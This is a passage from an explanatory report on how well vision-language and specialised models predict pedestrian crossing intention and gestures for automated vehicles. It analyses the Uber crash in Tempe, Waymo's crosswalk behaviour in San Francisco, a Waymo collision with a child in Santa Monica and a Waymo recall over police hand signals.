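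Common sense probably explains only part of the gain from the sentence about the car's speed. GPT-4V, like the specialised models, may also be copying the human driver's judgement, and the longer prompts make this easy by including the fact that the car is slowing down.

### Using the models without training

Zero-shot use means asking the model the question without first training it on crossing clips. Early results were modest. *OmniPredict* (Ham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reached 67% accuracy on JAAD with GPT-4o. Always answering "crossing" would be right for about 62% of the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels.

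The next table shows accuracy in the comparison by Azarmi and colleagues. The last column covers the front-camera part of the Waymo footage described earlier.

| Model | Type | JAAD, behaviour labels | PIE | Waymo footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | General | 74% | 81% | 74% |
| LLaVA-Next (7B) | General | 68% | 75% | 68% |
| PCPA | Specialised | 58% | 87% | 62% |
| Pedestrian Graph+ | Specialised | 70% | 89% | 64% |
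| PIP-Net | Specialised | not tested | 91% | 73% |

Azarmi and colleagues' results on PIE contradict their conclusion that the larger general models consistently outperform the specialised ones. PIP-Net beat GPT-4V by 10 percentage points and found 84% of the crossings, against 72% for GPT-4V. GPT-4V's AUC of 0.74 was lower than that of all seven specialised models in the comparison.

GPT-4V did lose less accuracy on unfamiliar footage. Its score fell by 7 points between PIE and the Waymo clips, compared with 18 for PIP-Net and 25 for PCPA. This is the study's best evidence that general knowledge helps on new streets. However, the Waymo test has only 94 clips, so the one-point difference there between GPT-4V and PIP-Net is about one clip. Azarmi and colleagues had also chosen their prompts partly on 90 other clips from the same Waymo collection, which gave GPT-4V some help that a true zero-shot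 test would exclude.

For all four general models on all three datasets, the AUC is exactly 0.01 above the F1 score, precision is 0.02 above F1 and recall is 0.01 below F1. Real measurements would be very unlikely to show this pattern in all twelve cases, so someone else needs to reproduce the scores before anyone relies on them.

In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts video directly, on JAAD clips that end one second before the moment to be predicted. They prompted the model to act as an automated vehicle, consider five things (movement, posture, the car's motion, the surroundings and the final judgement) and answer with one word, "crossing" or "not-crossing". They ran each clip five times to check that the answers were stable.

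Gemini was right 73% of the time, which Zambare and colleagues describe as a new state of the art. Its precision was 0.96, so it rarely raised a false alarm. But its recall was 0.69, so it missed about three crossings in ten, which is the more serious error for a car.

These figures also make it possible to work out how many of the clips showed a crossing. Call that share c. The model missed 31% of the crossings, and a precision of 0.96 means about 0.03 false alarms for every crossing. Together these errors made up 27% of all clips:

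c × (0.31 + 0.03) = 0.27, so c ≈ 0.8

Always answering "crossing" would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, more often than Gemini. The same calculation for Pedestrian Graph+, which Zambare and colleagues list at 70% accuracy, implies that about 63% of pedestrians crossed. The two models were apparently tested on different mixes of pedestrians, so their scores are not directly comparable. Gemini did distinguish pedestrians who crossed from those who didn't to some extent, with an AUC of about 0.76.

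Zambare and colleagues also varied the input:

| Input besides the video | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Box drawn around the pedestrian | 64% |
| Drawn box and box coordinates | 63% |
| Car's speed trend | 70% |
| Drawn box and speed trend | 73% |
| Drawn box, coordinates and speed trend | 68% |

Marking the pedestrian made no real difference by itself. Either most clips have one obvious pedestrian, or the model relied more on the whole scene than on the person. Adding coordinates lowered accuracy, although bounding boxes are the most important input for specialised models. Adding speed again improved accuracy the most, possibly for the same reason as before.

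Neither study produces the reliable probability of crossing that a planner needs. Gemini answered only yes or no. For GPT-4V's best prompt, the average log probability of the correct answer was −1.52, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%, assuming natural logarithms, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the remaining probability may have gone to other wordings of the correct answer, but a planner still can't use a number like this with a yielding threshold of 0.1%.

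### Fine-tuning and response time

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. The usual low-cost method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of numbers, with d rows and k columns, the adapted table is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For example, a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million numbers. With r = 16, the correction has only 65,536 numbers to learn, under 2% as many.

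*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot and fine-tuned models on the same test. The video came from a virtual-reality experiment in which pedestrians encountered automated shuttles in a shared space, and it showed the scene from the pedestrian's viewpoint. For each of 6,047 two-second clips, the model had to predict whether the pedestrian would cross or yield in the next second. No participant appeared in both the training and test sets.

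The baseline, a small specialised network, was right 72.7% of the time; always answering "yield" would have been right 56.7% of the time. The table shows some of the other results and how far a car travels at 40 km/h while the model computes its answer.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Time per clip | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zero-shot | 63.2% | 0.33 s | 3.7 m |
| Same model, asked to think step by step | 56.8% | 2.32 s | 26 m |
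| Same model, asked for detailed reasoning | 59.4% | 3.78 s | 42 m |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, zero-shot | 59.3% | 0.12 s | 1.3 m |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 77.7% | 0.12 s | 1.3 m |
| GroundVQA, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 0.007 s | 0.1 m |

No zero-shot model beat the baseline, but two models did after fine-tuning, by 5 and 6 percentage points. The better one, GroundVQA, was also by far the fastest. Its developers had pretrained it on first-person video, mainly of indoor activities, so its success may be due as much to training on a similar camera angle as to language.

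Asking the model to reason in words made it slower and less accurate. With either reasoning prompt, the model took so long to answer that a car at 40 km/h would have travelled more than 21 metres, the distance it needs to stop gently. A fast predictor could control the brakes in the meantime, but the written reasoning would come too late to help with the first decision.

The study's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the same models would do with a car's view. The pedestrian's camera shows the approaching shuttle and where the head turns, but not the posture, face or gestures that a car has to interpret. It also moves with the wearer, so the video can show that the person is already walking. The labels depend on walking speed, and people may take risks in virtual reality that they would avoid on a street. The comparison of methods is still relevant to cars. General models needed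 training on the task before they beat a small network, and longer reasoning did not make up for missing training.

Li and colleagues got their best result by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B with information about the wearer's gaze and movement. They report a 14.5% gain over the baseline. If that gain is relative, like the other gain they report, accuracy was about 83%. Without fine-tuning, adding gaze data as text made the model worse. A car can estimate how a pedestrian is moving, but it doesn't have gaze data from an eye tracker worn by the pedestrian.

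### Using only part of a model, or training a smaller one

A system can also use a vision-language model without having it generate text. *Optimizing Vision-Language Model for Road Crossing Intention Estimation* (Uziel and Bialer, 2025) describes ClipCross, a predictor built on OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of 512 numbers. A picture and a phrase that fits it get similar lists, so a program can measure how well they match by comparing their lists.

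ClipCross crops each frame to an area 15 times the size of the pedestrian's box and reduces the weight of everything outside the box. It combines 15 frames into one list of numbers and compares that list with 13 others that serve as learned descriptions. A small network then converts the results into probabilities for the two answers, which the system gives to a planner instead of a sentence.

The 13 descriptions were learned in training rather than written as ordinary phrases. Uziel and Bialer started with 38 written phrases, from "sitting on a bench near the sidewalk" to "preparing to step off the curb". Training pulled each description towards one of these phrases and then refined it. Afterwards, three of the 13 were closest to "away from the road" and three to "off the road". The other seven matched visible activities such as entering a car or walking across a zebra crossing. None was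 closest to "intending to cross the road", "hesitating before crossing" or "checking for oncoming traffic".

This suggests CLIP's knowledge of places and activities was more useful than its knowledge of words that describe intention. The evidence is indirect because a learned description can mean something different from the phrase nearest to it.

Uziel and Bialer claim state-of-the-art results for ClipCross on PIE, PSI and JAAD. But on PIE they predict what human viewers thought the pedestrian wanted to do, rather than whether the pedestrian crossed, and on JAAD they use the easier version, which includes bystanders. Their results therefore don't show that ClipCross predicts crossings better than PIP-Net. Li and colleagues put the Pedestrian Vision Language Model, which Munir and colleagues published in 2025, in the same group of methods, those that use a pretrained model to extract features.

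Distillation transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The large model, called the teacher, produces answers or explanations for the training clips, and the smaller model, called the student, learns to reproduce them. Only the student has to run in the car.

Ling, Qin and colleagues, in *VLMPed-CoT* (2026), combined distillation with two stages of fine-tuning on JAAD and PIE. They report results "superior or comparable" to the best existing models, and found that both the reasoning prompts and the two-stage training helped. Li and colleagues found that written reasoning lowers accuracy, but they asked an untrained model to generate its own reasoning, whereas the student model here learned from worked examples of reasoning about crossings. In a re-implementation, Hugging Face's *VLMPed-CoT*, the developer generated such examples with Gemini and trained a smaller model on them.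 If nobody filters the generated text, the smaller model also learns Gemini's mistakes.

### "Stop", "reverse" and "hail"

A model with general knowledge seems well suited to interpreting gestures, because their meaning depends on convention. A woman who holds up her palm may be about to cross, but she is also telling the driver what to do. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) call the first kind of intention self-intention and the second cross-intention. They tested cross-intention.

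They filmed one actor indoors against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. The eight videos, each one to four seconds long, show:

- standing idle;
- telling the car to go, move forward, follow or reverse;
- hailing it;
- telling it to stop while waving other vehicles on (two versions).

The researchers split the videos into 62 eight-frame segments of about a quarter of a second each. Three open models that can run offline had to choose among nine labels. For comparison, the researchers also derived labels from captions by licensed drivers.

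| Source of the label | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' captions | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

Two of the models gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2 chose "Stop" for 56 segments and "Hail" for the other six, so its 33% score probably reflects little more than the share of segments that showed a stop gesture. VideoLLaMA2 chose "Hail" for 53 segments. VideoLLaMA3 was fairly good at "Stop" and "Hail" (F1 above 0.70) but confused "Reverse" with "Stop" and "Left" with "Forward".

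These errors would have different consequences on a street. If a car mistakes "reverse" for "stop", it stays where it is, which is usually harmless unless it is blocking someone. Mistaking "stop" for "hail" might make it pull over towards a person who wants it to keep away.

A quarter of a second is very short for a gesture. Even the drivers' captions led to the wrong label in more than a quarter of cases, although the drivers had seen the whole video and knew its title. More footage did not obviously help the models. When Bossen and colleagues showed them the entire "reverse" video and asked for a description, VideoLLaMA2 still described a stop gesture, and Qwen2 changed its answer from "stop" to a possible hello or goodbye.

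One actor and eight videos are too few to give a reliable error rate, and larger or newer models may do much better. But the actor was close, alone and well lit, so a real street would be harder for the same models. Bossen and colleagues also filmed police officers directing cars around a bicycle race, but published that footage without labels or scores.

### Do the models have common sense?

A fluent explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. When Bossen and colleagues measured how closely captions matched a reference description, the drivers' captions averaged 0.54 and the three models' captions averaged between 0.44 and 0.50. The models scored nearly as well as the drivers on that measure but were much worse at naming the gesture. In an informal trial, ChatGPT-4o described a girl as raising an arm to wave or point when both her arms were at her sides.

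Li and colleagues found the same problem with moving vehicles. In one example, a model correctly identified the shuttle and where the pedestrian was heading, but reasoned that the shuttle was moving and had already passed, when it had stopped in front of the pedestrian. The reasoning would have made sense if the shuttle had been moving, but the model's knowledge of traffic did not help when it misread the image.

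The Gemini explanation that Zambare and colleagues print is accurate, but it describes a person who has already walked onto the crossing. Their scored tests required one-word answers, so they don't show whether good explanations accompany correct predictions. *PedestrianQA*, by Mishra, Gangisetty and Jawahar, pairs questions about intention with written reasons, so researchers could grade predictions and explanations separately.

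On the same tests, general models are not consistently more accurate than specialised ones. Specialised models are clearly ahead on PIE. On the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels, *ACIT* (Li and Müller, 2025) reports 70% accuracy for a new specialised model, no better than Pedestrian Graph+ three years earlier. GPT-4V's reported accuracy is higher, at 74%, but its AUC is 0.67, against 0.70 for Pedestrian Graph+. All the general models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and later ones may do better.

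The gains from fine-tuning are better evidence that pretraining helps, and Li and colleagues attribute them to language. However, their baseline already used image features from CLIP, which had learned from captions. They therefore compared two ways of using language pretraining, and their results cannot show how a model without any would have performed.

None of these studies isolates the kind of scene for which common sense first seemed useful. A direct test would use pairs of clips in which a pedestrian has the same position, posture and movement but a different reason for being there, such as waiting to cross in one and talking to a friend in the other. The car would have to travel at the same steady speed in both.

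## Three misjudged encounters: Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica

The tests described so far score a model's answers about people it has already detected, so they can't show how a whole vehicle acts on a wrong answer or what happens when a person stays out of sight until the last moment. Three encounters on American streets provide some evidence about both. In March 2018, a test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2024, a journalist in San Francisco found that robotaxis often drove past him when he stepped onto a crosswalk. In January 2026, a robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

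The evidence is much better for Tempe than for the other two encounters. Investigators there had the software's logs, which show what it computed from one tenth of a second to the next. For San Francisco and Santa Monica, the public record consists mostly of video, measured speeds and company statements.

### Tempe, March 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, at a place with no crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). An experimental driving system fitted by the ride-hailing company Uber was controlling the SUV. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

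The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how Uber's software predicted where a road user would go. The software combined a typical goal for that kind of road user with the user's previously recorded positions, called the tracking history. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it.

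Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's tracking history. It labelled unidentified objects "other", gave them no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians.

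It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The table shows what it computed instead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
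| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Until the last second and a half, each new classification reset the prediction to "stationary". When the software kept a classification long enough to build up some history, it predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, so the software used the wrong goal as well as discarding her history.

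A program that ignored what kind of object she was and simply extended her line of movement could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the median, the strip that separates the two directions of traffic. She entered the left through lane 1.7 seconds later, about 20 feet from that kerb, going by the lane widths in the NTSB's report. At the same pace, she would be about 43 feet from the kerb after another 3.9 seconds, inside the SUV's lane.

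At that moment the SUV was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at almost 45 mph. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 67 metres, so a correct prediction would have left just enough room for an ordinary stop.

In one passage, the NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The lack of an assigned goal explains why the software could not easily predict a crossing, but not why it classified a person as a vehicle. Her outline as she walked beside a bicycle at night may better explain that misclassification.

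People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Uber trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course.

The street also looked like a place where people might cross. The median had brick paving that resembled a footpath, and four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A human driver could infer from the signs that people had been crossing there, but the software had no way to use them to predict a pedestrian's path.

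### Why the SUV did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed Herzberg partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it had reclassified her as a bicycle moving fully into the SUV's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software first registered an emergency at that point.

Uber had restricted what the software could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than Uber allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. It used that second to verify the hazard and look for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. If the danger remained, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but did not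 brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable because sudden braking at 45 mph can cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. Still, the low yielding threshold worked out earlier favours acting on weak evidence when a person may be in danger, and Uber's rule delayed action even when the software had strong evidence.

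The one-second delay probably mattered a great deal. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the SUV about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have required a steady deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above Uber's limit of 7 but below the 9 or so that police measured for this SUV on this road. The calculation ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force, so the SUV might still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph.

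Volvo's own emergency brake could also have helped, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them, slowing the SUV would have avoided the collision by giving her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the SUV would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

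### The safety operator

The operator was the only remaining protection, because the software's braking was suppressed and Volvo's was switched off. About 6 seconds before the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. She looked up about 1 second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

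The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

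Uber had given the operator a job that people do badly, whichever phone she was looking at. The NTSB cites a large body of research showing that people pay less attention to an automated system when it rarely fails. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one operator. It rarely checked the video from the cameras that filmed its operators. The software gave her no warning when it began to suppress braking, and it sounded its first alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB counted Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

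Uber changed most of these features before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it could brake to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and stopped in time. Uber ran this simulation already knowing what had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual case.

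### San Francisco, 2024

Uber's software in Tempe failed to predict that a pedestrian would cross the road. The dispute over an encounter at a San Francisco crosswalk six years later was about whether a car should rely on such a prediction at all.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the *Washington Post*, tested more than 20 times whether Waymo's cars would stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home. In a video, he steps off the kerb, stops, and waits to see whether the approaching car will yield. The cars stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, which quotes his video and article. Darting into the street made them stop, but the amount of traffic, a second person beside him and a foot in the road made no consistent difference.

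Fowler also filmed ordinary crossings. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, he writes that he recorded more than a dozen cars failing to yield within a week, and that cars had passed him even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

Waymo replied that its cars use "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, to decide whether to stop. The software tries to distinguish someone about to cross from someone just waiting. It also accounts for the speed and distance of other vehicles, and a Waymo car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. Waymo did not admit to breaking any law, but it acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians.

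This reply may explain why standing still with a foot on the road was not enough. Fowler stopped after one step, which removed the forward motion the software was checking for. But careful pedestrians also step out far enough for drivers to see them, then wait until they are sure the car will stop. In the PIE recordings, many people who seemed to want to cross did not cross in front of the car.

A prediction that such a person will wait can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose the software calculates a 95% chance that Fowler will stay where he is, so the car keeps its speed. He then stays because the car is not slowing. The prediction was correct, but it reflected his caution and did not depend on whether he had the right to go first.

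### What the law requires at a crosswalk

Fowler says that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, and he calls it "classic Silicon Valley hubris" to put Waymo's predictions above a law that protects him. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that the cars should stop, but in the remarks Slashdot quotes, his argument is about the effect on traffic rather than the law. He proposes that Waymo's cars stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road surface of a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to do the same.

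Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing the road in a marked crosswalk. A driver approaching someone in a crosswalk must also slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect them. Pedestrians must not suddenly walk or run into the path of a car that is close enough to be an immediate hazard, and they must not delay traffic unnecessarily while in the crosswalk.

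The law does not mention a driver's estimate of whether the pedestrian will continue. That supports Fowler, since a person with both feet on the crosswalk doesn't lose the right of way by hesitating. It is less clear whether someone who takes one step and then deliberately stops is "crossing". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles gives drivers simpler advice: pedestrians have the right of way in a crosswalk, and drivers should let them cross.

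Waymo's point about other cars has some merit on a road with several lanes. If one car stops and the driver in the next lane does not, the stopped car may encourage the pedestrian to step into danger and also hide them from the other driver. Koopman answers that a visible stop could make the second driver stop too. Both effects are plausible, and filming how neighbouring drivers respond when a robotaxi yields in a trial would help show which is more common.

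Fowler's test can't establish how often Waymo's cars broke the law. If he made exactly 20 attempts and six cars stopped, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying stopping rate runs from about 15% to 52%, even if every attempt was independent. He tested mainly one crosswalk, and he knew what he was looking for. The published accounts don't give each car's distance when he stepped out. The speed limit was 35 mph, and a car at that speed needs about 41 metres to stop gently, so some cars may have been too close to do so.

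He also had no comparable count for human drivers, and he acknowledged that many of them don't stop either. His friends disagreed about the robotaxis. Some found them too careful on quiet streets, and others found them too aggressive around schools. The software has also changed since then. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes more assertive driving a year later. Even so, more than a dozen filmed failures at one crosswalk in one week show a recurring problem there.

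If cars had to stop for anyone with a foot on a crosswalk, people could stop a car without meaning to cross, and the software would be less able to ignore them. But human drivers face the same rule, and under crosswalk law the pedestrian's safety already justifies some delay.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software detected the person, or at least could have, several seconds before it had to act. In Santa Monica, the child was hidden until she ran out.

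At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across 24th Street near her school. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle. It braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her.

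Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's energy increases with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a worse injury. But the comparison comes from the company whose car hit her, and it assumes the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph, when a careful person might have been driving more slowly.

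The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) calls it the second recent inquiry into Waymo's cars near children; the other concerned school buses.

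According to NHTSA's notice, the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account released on 3 March, describes the event differently, based on video from the school and the Waymo car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went around the front of it and ran into the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September 2026.

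The difference affects what a driver could have expected. A single double-parked SUV may hide someone, but a queue of cars outside a school in the morning probably contains children, some of whom may get out before their car reaches the gate. The Waymo car had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so it had passed the place where the children were heading.

### Would a careful driver have slowed down earlier?

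The car was travelling well below the 25 mph limit where it hit the girl, but only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had therefore probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. The car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. Going from 15 to 17 mph in that distance required a gentle acceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared.

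Whether or not the car broke the limit, a small reduction in speed could have made a big difference. If a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever speed it starts from. Using Waymo's figures in miles per hour, the fall was at least

17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that started braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl. The attentive human in Waymo's model, braking from 17 mph, reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93, so a human driver would have had to be going about 9 or 10 mph to stop in time.

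This is a simplified calculation from approximate speeds, and the NTSB has not published a similar one. Real braking is not constant, and a slower car would have reached the girl's path a little later, when she was farther across. This later arrival probably strengthens the point, because she was running from the car's left to its right and had almost cleared its path when it hit her near its right headlight.

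The same reasoning gives a general way to choose a speed next to a place where someone may be hidden. The planner assumes that a person could appear at distance d, and keeps the speed v low enough to stop in that distance:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Suppose a child could appear 5 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the highest safe speed is about 25 km/h (16 mph). With a delay of 1 second, which is more realistic for a person, it is about 14 km/h (9 mph). An automated car that reacts quickly can therefore pass a queue faster than a human driver at the same level of safety, but it still has to limit its speed before anyone appears.

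A car that followed this formula beside every parked vehicle would crawl through most of a city, so the planner must estimate how likely it is that a person is behind each obstruction. General knowledge helps with that estimate. Morning drop-off outside a school, a crossing guard and children on the pavement all raise the probability, though they give no information about a particular child's posture or gaze. Slowing down also adds little time. Compared with driving at 17 mph, covering the 50 metres past the queue takes less than one extra second at 15 mph and less than five at 10 mph.

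A careful driver who noticed those signs would probably have slowed to 15 mph, perhaps less, before the girl was visible, though many ordinary drivers would not have. Waymo's car may already have been going slowly because of the school, or it may still have been accelerating from a stop sign. Investigators can request the car's recorded speed plan, which would show the reason.

### Faults that a crossing benchmark would not count

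None of the faults alleged in these cases would lower a model's score on the crossing benchmarks described earlier.

In Tempe, the software could classify people as pedestrians but never classified Herzberg as one, and it did not assign an explicit goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Benchmarks give the model a box that annotators have already labelled as a pedestrian, so they don't test the step where Uber's software first went wrong. Even a very good crossing predictor would not have helped if the system used it only for objects classified as pedestrians.

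In San Francisco, the prediction may often have been right. If a man steps out and then waits, a benchmark would count the prediction that he will not cross in front of the car as correct. The alleged fault is that the planner used this prediction to decide who should go first, even though that order is already set by law. A more accurate predictor could even make the problem worse, because it would assign a higher probability to a cautious pedestrian giving way.

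In Santa Monica, the Waymo car apparently could not see the girl before she started to cross, so it had nobody whose intentions it could predict. It braked once she was visible. The common benchmark would leave out a case like this, because it includes only pedestrians who are visible before they start to cross. If investigators fault the car's driving, it will probably be for how fast it approached the queue.

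## Reading a police officer's hand signals: the Waymo recall of November 2026

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand, then moved off too soon and hit another vehicle. Unlike the software in Tempe, which never recognised a pedestrian, the Waymo software detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but did not obey it for long enough.

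AutoSpies, a car news site, summarises Waymo's report to NHTSA (number 26E087). One of the officers controlling an intersection waved the robotaxi to a stop, and cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story, also says that the car had followed the officer's directions before it lost sight of the officer. In the AutoSpies summary the car hit a vehicle, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions "a collision involving an officer directing traffic", which could suggest that it hit the officer.

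AutoSpies adds its own interpretation, that the car "apparently forgot" the command. The site is not a strong source, though its account fits the Reuters one. Neither outlet reports how long the officer was hidden or what colour the traffic light was, and both details would help explain why the car moved.

The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. That appears to be the company's entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, along with a second recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes.

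The repair was complete before the recall began, and no car had to go to a garage. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, about an earlier case, explains that federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already fixed it. AutoSpies writes that the timing also reflected discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The delay before the filing was more important. The first updates came about four months after the collision, and the last car received them after about six.

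### What a car must do to obey a hand signal

The car has to identify the person who is directing traffic. An officer in the middle of an intersection stands where a pedestrian would usually be crossing, but doesn't intend to go anywhere. A system that only predicts whether someone will step into the car's path can't identify who is directing traffic.

The car must next recognise the gesture, which is harder from a distance. The officer may be standing 10 metres beyond the line where the car should stop, so a car at 40 km/h would have to begin gentle braking about 31 metres from the officer, outside the 25-metre range of Waymo's pose challenge. However, a car can slow down for a person in the road before it has worked out what the gesture means. The vision-language models that Bossen and colleagues tested confused some gestures even at one or two metres.

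The car also has to establish whether the person has authority to direct traffic, which is difficult enough to need separate treatment below.

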